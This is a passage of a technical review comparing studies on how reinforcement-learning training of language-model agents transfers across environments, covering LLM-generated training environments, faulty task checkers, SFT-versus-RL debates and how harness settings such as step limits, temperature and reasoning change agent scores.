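SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both properties, and training on them reduced performance in other environments the least. Realism didn't seem to matter. Agents trained on Sokoban's abstract grids did better in SciWorld than agents trained in ALFWorld's households.

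Four environments are far too few to establish such a correlation, particularly when researchers choose the properties after seeing the results. The measure of planning complexity is also hard to separate from the starting model's success rate. The lower the success rate, the longer the rollouts, as expected when every failure counts as 50 steps. The correlation could arise because training on tasks the model usually fails does less harm, whether or not those tasks need long plans. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

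The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that SciWorld and Sokoban look better only because the agents learned less there. They trained the Sokoban agents for 300 steps, until those agents had improved more in Sokoban than the ALFWorld agents had in ALFWorld. The Sokoban agents still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld agents in other environments.

To test the effect of state richness directly, the researchers added irrelevant text to the observations during training. The additions included extra objects, such as a dusty jar, in ALFWorld; advertisements and unsuitable products in WebShop; and debris outside the grid in Sokoban. The tasks, valid actions and rewards stayed the same. Tobin and colleagues similarly put irrelevant objects in their training pictures.

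The added text raised the average held-out score for all three training environments and both starting models. The average improvement across the 15 held-out scores was 2.8 points, and scores in the training environments changed little. This is better evidence than the correlation, because only the observations changed. But 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before training, so the added text mostly made the drop smaller. The experiment also tested only one way of making observations richer. Learning to ignore irrelevant text may not have the same effect as learning to use more relevant information.

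Some of the published percentages for this experiment are unreliable. The paper's table lists relative improvements of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5% for agents trained from the WebShop start, but the paper's formula and scores give about 20%, 22% and 30%. The paper's text gives the first improvement as 7.0%. The percentages for the warm-up start match the scores.

Compared with agents trained from the WebShop start, those trained from the warm-up start kept more of their ability in all the environments the supervised warm-up data covered, but lost more in Sokoban, which the data left out. The data included WebShop, and training in Sokoban cut the WebShop success rate by only 11% with the warm-up start, compared with 56% with the WebShop start. Training in WebShop lowered the Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up start, but raised it slightly, from 12.5% to 12.8%, with the WebShop start.

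Liu and colleagues see a trade-off in which the warm-up protects the abilities it covers but makes others easier to lose. The claim that it makes others easier to lose depends on a single environment where all the scores are low. The figures also conflict again for agents trained in ALFWorld and tested in WebShop, with 10.8% and 17.8% in the warm-up table but 15.2% and 30.5% in the main results. The warm-up reduces the loss in both sets of figures, but by very different amounts.

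### Why the two studies disagree

WebShop and ALFWorld are the only environments in both studies, so only two kinds of transfer can be compared directly. The table gives the change in points.

| Study and starting model | ALFWorld to WebShop | WebShop to ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | +6.6 | +9.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | +5.7 | −2.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, WebShop start | −19.2 | −15.0 |
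| Liu and colleagues, warm-up start | −7.8 | −4.9 |

The two studies' results conflict even for the same pairs of environments, so the choice of environments can't fully explain the conflict. The algorithm can't explain it either, since both studies used GRPO. Both also had the agent write out its reasoning before each action.

The starting models' earlier training is a likely cause. Xi and colleagues took the Qwen models as released, so training in any environment could teach them habits that are useful in every environment, such as writing commands in the required format. The Llama models had already been trained in at least one agent environment. They may have learned these habits there, which would leave them less to gain from further training and more to lose.

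Training in a new environment doesn't always cause large losses in an earlier one, though. Xi and colleagues trained an agent in WebShop and then in ALFWorld, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 85.99. Liu and colleagues' agent lost more than half of its success rate after the same change of environment. It had trained in WebShop for only 20 steps, whereas Xi and colleagues trained their agent until its performance levelled off. Agents may lose skills more easily when they have only just begun to learn them, but the two agents also came from different model families.

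The prompts also differed. Liu and colleagues listed the admissible actions in all four environments, so the Llama agents still had a list when they moved to another environment. Xi and colleagues' explanation for the harm from BabyAI therefore can't account for those agents' losses. A list may also make the starting model better at a new environment, because it doesn't have to guess the commands, and this would leave less room for positive transfer.

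The studies also scored agents differently. In WebShop, Xi and colleagues gave partial credit for a product that met some of the requirements, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. An improvement that fell short of complete success could raise an agent's score only under the first method. The studies set different limits on the number of actions, too.

Neither study varies these conditions one at a time. A direct test would train the same Qwen and Llama models from the same kinds of starting point, with and without lists of valid actions, and score them all the same way.

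### Transfer between visual games

*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides two more matrices, both for agents that receive images. The software contains 179 environments, and the agents start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that accepts images and text.

The first matrix covers six categories of single-turn puzzles, including geometry, logic and graphs. For each category, the researchers trained an agent on all but two of the environments, then tested it on the two withheld environments from every category. Of the 30 scores outside the agents' training categories, 25 improved. The average gain was 3.8 points, close to the result of Xi and colleagues.

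Meng and colleagues conclude that training on categories with varied skills transfers broadly, while training on narrow ones can do harm. They rank "cognition", which has puzzles on rotation and visual patterns, first and geometry last. Their ranking adds up the gains in all categories, including the one used for training. If only the other categories are counted, cognition falls to fifth and geometry stays last. The evidence that narrow training transfers poorly therefore comes mostly from geometry. Agents trained on geometry lost 3.4 points on the "puzzles" category and 1.1 on algorithmic tasks. Meng and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that these agents learned to read an answer directly off the picture, whereas algorithmic tasks require working through steps.

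The second matrix covers four games in which the agent acts over many turns. Scores are average returns multiplied by 100.

| Trained in | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

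Eleven of the twelve held-out scores improved. The largest gains were in FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The starting model almost never managed this, but training in any of the other games raised its score to at least 26. Minesweeper and 2048 have little in common with crossing ice, so the agents may have learned something more general, such as giving a valid move every turn. This is only a guess without figures on how many of the starting model's moves were valid. It would fit the idea that a model with no agent training still has general habits it can learn from almost any environment.

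In other experiments from the same study, agents trained in Sokoban improved steadily when the prompt included the rules of the game, but hardly improved when it left them out. This effect was on learning in the training game, and Meng and colleagues did not repeat the transfer matrix with different prompts. Still, it is a reason to take seriously the difference between the prompts used by Xi and colleagues and those used by Liu and colleagues.

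### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

All the agents in these matrices finished their training with reinforcement learning (RL). Many researchers expect supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate recorded examples, to transfer worse. An experiment in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is an influential source of this view.

The experiment used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards in a calculation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real streets. It trained with compass commands such as "northeast" but had to use relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test. The prompt included the new rule in both tasks. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

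Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised training so that it answered in the right format. They then continued with either more supervised training or reinforcement learning with PPO. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved in GeneralPoints and of correct steps in V-IRL, both under the new rules.

| Task | Starting score | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
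|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in all four cases, while supervised training reduced it. But these tests change one rule or set of commands within a familiar task, which is a much smaller step than moving from household tasks to shopping tasks.

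Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure of supervised training in GeneralPoints and Sokoban and looked for its cause. Their Sokoban models learned to write "up", "down", "left" and "right", and most failed when the prompt replaced these words with numbers or letters. The researchers then built a fake environment where the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the original words. The models did about as well there as in ordinary Sokoban. They could still solve the puzzle, but they ignored the instruction about how to write the moves, which had never changed during training.

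Lin and colleagues' remedy was to replace the four commands with random words in each training example and explain those words in the prompt. The models then performed much better with unfamiliar commands. Their performance in the fake environment fell sharply, as expected if they were now using the instructions. Fixed commands may also explain the collapse in V-IRL, where the compass commands stayed the same throughout training, but Lin and colleagues didn't test the remedy on that task.

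Varied prompts weren't enough for harder puzzles, such as Sokoban with a larger grid or a second box. For those, the models also needed training examples with worked reasoning. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. However, the examples were correct answers from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that a model can acquire general skills by imitating good enough examples, but not that developers can do without reinforcement learning.

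The amount of data also matters. A model in reinforcement learning generates many attempts at each problem, while a supervised model may see only one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen models in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Supervised training generalised much better when it used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, and as well as reinforcement learning when the total number of attempts was the same. It did better than reinforcement learning when it also used examples from a careful mixture of sources.

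Other researchers accept that ordinary supervised training generalises worse than reinforcement learning and try to improve it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the examples used to train models that read images. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) keeps the examples but gives less weight to those the model predicts poorly, so that unfamiliar answers change the model less.

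*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many of these comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones. The same distinction applies to the transfer matrices. Llama lost an ability when its WebShop score fell after training in Sokoban, while Qwen, whose WebShop score rose after training in SearchQA, gained one or became better at using one it already had. Imitation and reinforcement learning could differ in how well they preserve old abilities but not in how well they add new ones, or the reverse. Neither Xi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a matching set of agents by imitation alone, so their matrices can't show which method transfers better between environments.

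## Training environments written or simulated by language models

Xi et al. and Liu et al. trained agents in a total of seven environments, all built by people. Developers who want hundreds of environments can use a language model to produce them. PAIRED's generator could only rearrange the blocks of a maze, but a language model can also write new rules and commands, such as those of a veterinary clinic's booking system.

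The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to create training environments with language models. In the first, a language model writes a program that responds to the agent's actions. The survey lists RLVE, a set of 400 environments with adaptive difficulty, among these programs. In the second, a neural model simulates the environment by reading each action and writing the response itself. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counts SynthTools, a framework for generating synthetic tools, among the simulators.

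### Programs and simulators

Suppose an agent in an online shop cancels order 17 and asks about it ten steps later. If the shop is a program, it records the cancellation in a database and reads the same entry when the agent asks. If a language model simulates the shop, it has to work out the order's status from the record of the rollout, and it may report that the order has shipped or describe an order that never existed.

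| | Program with a stored state | Neural simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Every response uses the same stored data | The model has to infer the current state from the record |
| Cost | Mostly paid once, to write the program | One model call for every action |
| Reward | Code can inspect the final data | Usually another model's opinion of the rollout |
| Typical error | A bug, repeated in every rollout | An invented or contradictory response |

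Small errors add up over a long rollout. Li and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 99% per step for models trained to simulate structured environments such as ALFWorld. At 99%, if errors are independent, a simulator gets every response in a 20-step rollout right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

Program environments also cost much less than environments simulated by a language model. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) paid about $57 in model fees per 100 program environments. Each training update used 1,024 rollouts of up to 20 turns, so a simulator might have had to respond to more than 20,000 actions per update.

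Simulators can, however, respond to requests no programmer anticipated, which makes them well suited to conversation. EnvScaler's environments are programs, but when a task requires the agent to talk to a user, a language model plays the user.

### One environment from start to finish

EnvScaler produced 191 environments. One of them is a messaging app, whose code Song and colleagues print in full.

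The pipeline starts by finding a theme. A language model searches existing collections of tool-use tasks for those that depend on stored data, then describes an environment where each task might occur. The pipeline then removes near-duplicates. For the messaging app, the model planned four kinds of record (users, contacts, messages and conversations) and some rules, such as allowing only registered users to send messages.

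Next, the model writes a function for each tool. The messaging app has 20 tools, of which 11 look something up and 9 change the stored data. The average environment has about 19 tools.

Two other language models then test the environment. One sends requests without seeing the code, some of them deliberately invalid. The other reads the code, the response and the change in the data, and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues ran 100 tests per environment and required a pass rate of 85%, which removed 75 of the 266 candidates.

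An environment also needs data and tasks. In the messaging app's starting data, an invitation from Brandon to Gabby has failed to arrive. The agent has to do the following:

- add Gabby to Brandon's contacts, after checking her number
- send her a corrected invitation and mark it as delivered
- link the new message to the existing conversation between them, then archive that conversation
- delete the failed message
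- send a status update to Alice, and mark an earlier message to her as read.

Finally, the model splits the task into conditions, nine in this case, and writes a function to check each one. The functions check only the final data, so the agent can complete the task in any way. Its reward is the fraction of checks it passes. Song and colleagues created about 7,000 such scenarios across 191 environments. At their average costs of $1.02 per environment and 6.35 cents per scenario, the total would be roughly $640.

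Of the 191 environments, 140 were for imitation and 51 were for reinforcement learning. In the imitation environments, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, generated about 9,000 rollouts for smaller Qwen3 models to copy.

The checks for the messaging task have faults that Song and colleagues don't discuss. The tool for archiving a conversation adds it to a separate list, but the check looks for a field in the conversation itself, which no tool ever sets. The check for linking the new message only tests that the conversation no longer points to the failed one, so deleting the failed message is enough to pass. The check on Gabby's phone number passes from the start because she is already one of Alice's contacts. Applying the printed checks to different behaviours gives these scores:

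| What the agent does | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 9 |
| Deletes the failed message and stops | 3 of 9 |
| Everything except archiving | 8 of 9 |
| Everything, but archives the wrong conversation | 8 of 9 |
| Everything correctly | 8 of 9 |

In the paper's example rollout, the agent makes the mistake in the fourth row. It creates a second conversation between Brandon and Gabby and archives that one.

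A check that no agent can pass doesn't distort GRPO much, since all attempts at the task lose the same amount of reward. But the agent can't learn from that check to archive the right conversation, and it may learn to skip archiving.

To estimate how common such faults are, Wang and colleagues had two language models look for bugs in 100 environments each from EnvScaler and Agent World Model. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, an estimated 57% of EnvScaler's tasks and 14% of Agent World Model's were blocked by bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimates were 47% and 12%. These estimates come from Agent World Model's developers, and the judges can make mistakes. Song and colleagues, who developed EnvScaler, reported high quality scores for its environments, but they scored the tools, not the checks that decide whether a task succeeded.

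Agent World Model creates the parts in a different order, which may explain some of the difference. It first writes ten tasks for each theme, then designs a database and tools that make those tasks possible. If the code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the model, up to five times. This produces 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks in total. Each environment has an average of 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.

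### Scores on other benchmarks

Song and colleagues tested their agents on three tool-use benchmarks. The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has eight environments, including a file system and a vehicle's controls. In τ-bench, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline and must follow the company's rules. ACEBench-Agent includes food delivery and travel booking. Each cell gives the score before training, after imitation, and after imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

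| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8 → 18.1 → 23.0 | 12.5 → 17.4 → 16.3 | 32.0 → 43.6 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.4 → 34.9 → 38.0 | 33.4 → 38.2 → 41.1 | 55.3 → 66.7 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 37.0 → 41.9 | 38.2 → 41.4 → 44.8 | 60.0 → 71.7 → 72.5 |

All three models scored higher on all three benchmarks after training. The gains on ACEBench-Agent are the least precise because it has only 50 tasks, each worth about two points.

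Imitation accounts for much of the improvement, and the smaller models may have picked up the larger model's general skill as well as what they learned from the environments. Reinforcement learning without imitation better isolates the effect of the environments. It raised the 8B model's score by 8.7 points on BFCL, 4.1 on τ-bench and 3.1 on ACEBench-Agent. (The paper's table seems to swap the names of the last two benchmarks.) The 1.7B model gained 2.4 points on BFCL and less than one point on each of the others.

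Wang and colleagues trained with only reinforcement learning, using GRPO, in 526 of their environments. They tested Qwen3 models on all of BFCL, on τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company to the shop and the airline, and on MCP-Universe, where agents use real online services. They also tested the models Song and colleagues had released.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
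|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 4B | 54.9 | 64.5 | 54.1 |
| | 8B | 53.8 | 65.9 | 36.8 |
| | 14B | 61.3 | 70.2 | – |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 22.6 | 29.0 |
| | 8B | 26.4 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| | 14B | 36.7 | 39.0 | – |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| | 8B | 6.7 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| | 14B | 8.4 | 12.3 | – |

Agent World Model improved all nine scores, but the gains on MCP-Universe are small in absolute terms. The published percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, which means the 8B model went from 12 solved tasks to 20 and the 4B model from 11 to 12.

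Part of the large gains on BFCL may come from the trained agents' familiarity with the tool-calling interface. During training, the agents had to use one tool to list the available tools and another to call them, and a badly formed call ended the rollout with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks to the same two-tool interface, which the trained agents, unlike the original models, had practised using.

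The pattern of gains fits this explanation. In BFCL's two single-turn categories, the 8B model improved from 59.6 to 80.4 and from 58.0 to 72.4. In the multi-turn category, it improved only from 43.9 to 45.0, and the 4B model got slightly worse. When Wang and colleagues grouped the BFCL tasks by the number of tool calls they require, the 8B model gained 26.7 points on the simplest group and 1.1 on the hardest. The relative gain on the hardest group was under 3%, although they say that the relative gain on hard tasks "remains substantial". On τ²-bench the gains were more even, at 9.3 points for the simplest tasks and 4.5 for the hardest.

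The interface may also have put EnvScaler's agents at a disadvantage, since they had trained with a different one. Even the untrained 8B model scored 15 points higher on multi-turn BFCL in Wang and colleagues' test than in Song and colleagues', so scores from the two papers are not comparable. The collapse of EnvScaler's 8B model on BFCL is therefore weak evidence against its environments.

An important similarity between all these benchmarks and the training environments is that the agent acts by sending structured requests to named tools. The subjects also overlap, since Agent World Model's themes include shopping and travel, and τ²-bench has a shop and an airline. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, moving from one shop to another is "in-domain". Despite these similarities, Wang and colleagues call the benchmarks out of distribution, which is reasonable in that they did not generate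 environments to match them.

Agent World Model deliberately leaves information retrieval out of its training environments, so the web search category of MCP-Universe differs more from them than the other categories do. None of the paper's three agents improved on web search by more than one task.

*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, tests its agents more widely, on 23 benchmarks that include software engineering, web search and mathematics. For each environment, an agent collects real data from the web instead of inventing it. The pipeline produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. Agents based on Qwen3-8B scored 61.8% on τ²-bench, 51.4% on a later version of BFCL and 8.9% on MCP-Mark, another tool-use benchmark. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 5.8% on MCP-Mark without this training. But the 8B agents had first imitated 40,000 rollouts from a version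 of ByteDance's own Doubao model, so, as with EnvScaler, their scores don't show how much the environments contributed.

### What the checker contributes

Code can check the final data in a program environment, but the check can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a task where the agent had to create a routine. The agent succeeded without changing the database, so a check that expected a change would have reported a failure.

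A language model that only reads the rollout makes different mistakes. In another example, a misleading error led the agent to duplicate an event and add a session to the copy. The agent's calls worked, so the rollout looked successful, but the event named in the task had not changed.

Agent World Model therefore uses both code and a language model to score rollouts. Code compares the database before and after the rollout, and GPT-5 judges the outcome from this comparison and the rollout itself. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 for any other outcome.

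Wang and colleagues also trained agents in the same environments with each kind of checker alone. Separately, they trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the responses. The table shows the agents' scores averaged over the 4B, 8B and 14B models.

| Training | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| Simulated responses | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
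| Programs, language model as checker | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Programs, code as checker | 60.2 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Programs, both combined | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

The combined checker made a larger difference than the switch from simulated responses to programs. When a language model was the only checker, agents trained in programs did about as well on BFCL and τ²-bench as those trained with simulated responses. These scores suggest that much of the advantage of programs comes from having a database for the checker to inspect, whereas Wang and colleagues attribute it to the programs' consistent responses.

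On τ²-bench, only the combined checker raised the average above that of the untrained models. Hundreds of varied environments evidently don't help much if the rewards are poor. Part of the combined checker's advantage may come from its 0.1 reward for partial success, which the code-only version didn't give.

The paper also claims that checking by code alone works better than checking by a language model alone, but code did better in only three of the nine individual scores behind the averages.

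To test whether the combined checker is reliable, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge 100 rollouts five times each. Its verdict on whether the agent had succeeded varied for about 9% of the rollouts. This test measures consistency but not accuracy, because the judge could make the same mistake all five times.

*Agent-World* filters its tools and tasks before training. It keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests, so a tool that fails 40% of them can remain. An agent attempts each task five times, and the pipeline discards the task unless at least two attempts succeed. This removes most impossible tasks, but also hard ones that the agent rarely solves. Scoring levels by learnability has a similar effect.

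### More environments or more practice

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by imitation on varying numbers of environments. Its scores on BFCL and ACEBench-Agent rose most steeply between 0 and 20 environments, then more slowly up to the full set of 140.

The smaller sets came from the same 9,000 recorded rollouts, so fewer environments also meant fewer rollouts. Twenty environments would supply about 1,300 on average. The curve therefore can't show whether the agent benefited from the variety of environments or the amount of data. The first part of the curve also includes what the model learned from its first examples of the larger model's behaviour, and it might have learned this from a single environment.

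In a more informative experiment, the researchers ranked the training environments by how closely their descriptions and tools resembled those in BFCL, then trained one model on the more similar half and another on the less similar half. Both scored about 32 on multi-turn BFCL, compared with 25.4 before training and 34.9 after training on all the environments. Close resemblance to the benchmark therefore seems to matter little, at least among environments that all use tools in the same way.

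Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in 10, 100 and 526 environments. With 10, the agent did much worse on the benchmarks than the untrained model, a decline they attribute to overfitting. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further.

This curve has a similar problem. The full training set has 3,315 tasks, or about six per environment, so 10 environments would contain about 63 tasks, and each training update uses 64. If the small run also lasted 96 updates, the agent practised each task nearly 100 times, compared with about twice in the full run. That repetition could have caused the decline even if the tasks had come from many environments. Xi and colleagues' agents trained in just one environment and still improved slightly elsewhere on average, so training in few environments doesn't always cause a decline.

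*Agent-World* also reports that average performance on selected parts of three benchmarks rises with the number of training environments. It adds a loop that tests the agent in up to 100 environments and generates new training tasks for those where the agent does badly. The paper describes these test environments as held out, but an environment is no longer held out once the agent has trained on new tasks in it. This does not affect the external benchmarks.

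An experimenter could separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more training by keeping the number of tasks and updates fixed and spreading the tasks over 10, 100 or 500 environments. None of these three papers describes such a test.

More environments did not always produce better agents. On τ²-bench, EnvScaler's agents, trained in 191 environments, beat Agent World Model's, trained in 526, by about 6 points at both 4B and 8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks from which EnvScaler derived its themes may overlap with the benchmark. But EnvScaler's agents had also learned to imitate a larger model and practised talking to a simulated user, while Agent World Model's had done neither. The conversation practice could explain the difference without any overlap, since τ²-bench consists of conversations with customers.

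Song and colleagues found a similar effect within BFCL, where the 8B model did not improve on tasks that lacked a necessary tool, even after imitation training in all 140 environments. They attribute this to the training data, which contained no such cases.

The amount of data can't make up for this either. In a comparison without written reasoning, Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three datasets:

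| Training data | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 20.2 | 30.6 |
| APIGen, 60,000 single-turn examples | 6.8 | 14.7 | 20.8 |
| APIGen-MT, 5,000 conversations in τ-bench's two environments | 3.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| EnvScaler | 17.9 | 18.6 | 41.7 |

The largest dataset was the least useful. APIGen-MT helped a great deal in the two environments it came from but lowered the BFCL score. EnvScaler's data produced the largest gains on the other two benchmarks and a small loss on τ-bench. Song and colleagues think τ-bench depends more on reasoning, which they had removed from the training examples. The datasets also differ in format. APIGen-MT contains only conversations, and the model trained on it tended to talk to the user before using any tools, which doesn't suit BFCL.

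## How the way an agent is queried changes its results

A language model only turns text into text, so to act in an environment it needs a harness, the software that builds its prompts, keeps its history and passes its actions on. The same model can get very different scores in the same environment with different harnesses. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored much higher on multi-turn BFCL in Wang and colleagues' tests than in Song and colleagues'. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from how the two teams ran the test.

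### One query of a language-model agent

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has to put a heated mug in a cabinet and has just carried the mug to the microwave. The next query goes like this:

1. The harness writes a prompt with the instruction, some record of earlier steps and the latest observation. Some harnesses add a list of the actions that are valid at this point.
2. The model writes its reasoning, if the harness allows any, and then a command such as "open microwave 1".
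3. The harness finds the command in this text and sends it to the environment.
4. The environment updates its state and returns a new observation, or "Nothing happens." if the command was invalid.
5. The harness adds the step to the history and builds the next prompt, unless the agent has succeeded or reached the turn limit.

Between queries, the model retains only what the harness puts in the next prompt. If the harness keeps the commands but drops the reasoning, a model that worked out where a mug was will have a record of opening a drawer, but not of why it did so.

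The step limit alone can greatly change a score. Liu and colleagues allowed 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. An agent with a 5% chance of finishing at each step would succeed in 54% of rollouts with a limit of 15 steps and 92% with a limit of 50.

Sampling temperature, T, controls how random the model's choices are. The software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.4 changes these to 73% and 27%. Near zero, the model always picks the more likely word. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for training rollouts and 0.4 for tests. Keshari's Procgen agents did worse than random play in the game miner because they always took the most probable action.

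### Action chunks

A robot may need new movement commands many times a second, and a large network can be too slow to compute each one from a new image. Many robot policies therefore output an action chunk, a series of consecutive actions from one query. The policy receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and outputs perhaps the next 20 movements. The robot carries out some or all of them before the next query.

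If a robot gets 20 movements from each query and carries them all out at 10 per second, it acts for two seconds without using a new picture. If someone pushes the mug it is reaching for just after a query, its hand keeps moving towards the mug's old position until it has finished all 20 movements. Carrying out only the first five before querying again cuts the longest delay to half a second, but a one-minute task then takes 120 queries instead of 30.

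Frequent queries can also make a robot switch back and forth between plans. Suppose it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and its policy picks a side at random at every query. To get past, it has to keep to one side for 20 movements. A robot that carries out the whole chunk always does so. A robot that makes five movements per query has to pick the same side four times in a row, which has probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. In practice the odds should be better, because after the first few movements the picture shows the hand nearer to one side. The same problem arises in Ghosh and colleagues' branching tree.

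Changed conditions could favour either short chunks with frequent queries or long chunks with fewer queries. On a slippery table, objects slide further than they did in training, so the later movements in a chunk go wrong sooner and short chunks should help. But if unfamiliar lighting makes the policy misread some pictures, each extra query adds another chance of error. The schedule that worked best in the training rooms may therefore not be the best in a new room.

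The table lists the settings that can differ between two tests of the same weights.

| Setting | What the experimenter chooses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Whether the model reasons before each action, and at what length |
| History | Which earlier steps, notes and reasoning go into the next prompt |
| Turn limit | How many actions a rollout may contain |
| Temperature | How random the choice of words or actions is |
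| Listed actions | Whether the prompt names the valid actions |
| Actions per query | How much of a chunk the agent carries out before it gets a new observation |
| Attempts | How often the agent may retry, and what it remembers from earlier tries |

### Reasoning before each action

Liu and colleagues trained and tested a second set of Llama agents that output a command without writing any reasoning first. The table shows success rates in percent, first with reasoning and then without it. The WebShop start and the warm-up start are the same starting models as before.

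| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop start | ALFWorld | 73.0 → 77.0 | 15.2 → 0.8 | 14.0 → 7.5 |
| | WebShop | 10.8 → 8.2 | 58.0 → 62.0 | 12.8 → 17.8 |
| | Sokoban | 20.5 → 16.0 | 15.0 → 17.2 | 48.5 → 35.5 |
| Warm-up start | ALFWorld | 82.5 → 73.2 | 30.5 → 1.0 | 9.8 → 6.5 |
| | WebShop | 17.0 → 4.5 | 67.0 → 52.8 | 9.0 → 12.5 |
| | Sokoban | 20.0 → 9.2 | 34.0 → 25.8 | 49.8 → 74.8 |
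| | SciWorld | 19.8 → 6.2 | 35.8 → 32.5 | 12.0 → 14.0 |

Fifteen of these cells are for environments the agent didn't train in. They average 18.4% with reasoning and 12.0% without. The largest drop is in WebShop, where the agent trained in ALFWorld from the warm-up start has a success rate of 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. Results in SciWorld are also higher with reasoning, at 13.8% against 11.0% after WebShop training and 13.0% against 7.8% after Sokoban training.

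Removing reasoning improved results in four of the fifteen tests. Three of these were in Sokoban, where the two agents trained in WebShop, one from each start, and the agent trained in SciWorld did better without it. The fourth was in WebShop, where the agent trained in Sokoban from the WebShop start improved slightly. In the training environments, removing reasoning hurt four of the seven agents and helped the other three, including the Sokoban agent from the warm-up start, which scored 25 points higher without it.

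The paper also reports these changes as percentages, which are best ignored because several are below −100% and a success rate can't fall by more than 100%.

Liu and colleagues think that an agent forced to spell out its reasoning is less likely to settle on shortcuts that work only in its training environment. The experiment can't separate this from the simpler possibility that reasoning helps during the test. But the collapse in WebShop can't come only from the missing reasoning at test time, because agents trained from the same starting point in Sokoban and SciWorld also didn't reason and still succeeded in 25.8% and 32.5% of WebShop tasks. Something about training in ALFWorld without reasoning must have caused the collapse. Perhaps the agent kept writing household commands in WebShop. Counting its invalid commands would show whether it did.

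The comparison also lacks scores for the starting models without reasoning, so the agents' transfer gain without reasoning can't be calculated. With reasoning, the warm-up start scored 38.3% in WebShop and the ALFWorld agent scored 30.5%, so training in ALFWorld lowered the score by 7.8 points. The ALFWorld agent scored 1.0% without reasoning, which is 37.3 points below the warm-up start's score with reasoning, but that difference combines the effects of training and of turning reasoning off.

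### Several attempts at the same task

Users who can let an agent retry a task may prefer a different agent from users who can't. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, trains agents for users who can allow retries. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting state. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The harness adds the reflection and the record of the failed attempt to the next prompt. The model's weights don't change between attempts.

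In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit only for rewards in its own rollout. LaMer also gives it part of the credit for later attempts. If gₙ is the return from the rest of attempt n, and gₙ₊₁ and gₙ₊₂ are the returns of the next two attempts, the credit is

Gₙ = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later attempts. The reflection is also trained, using the reward from the attempt that follows it.

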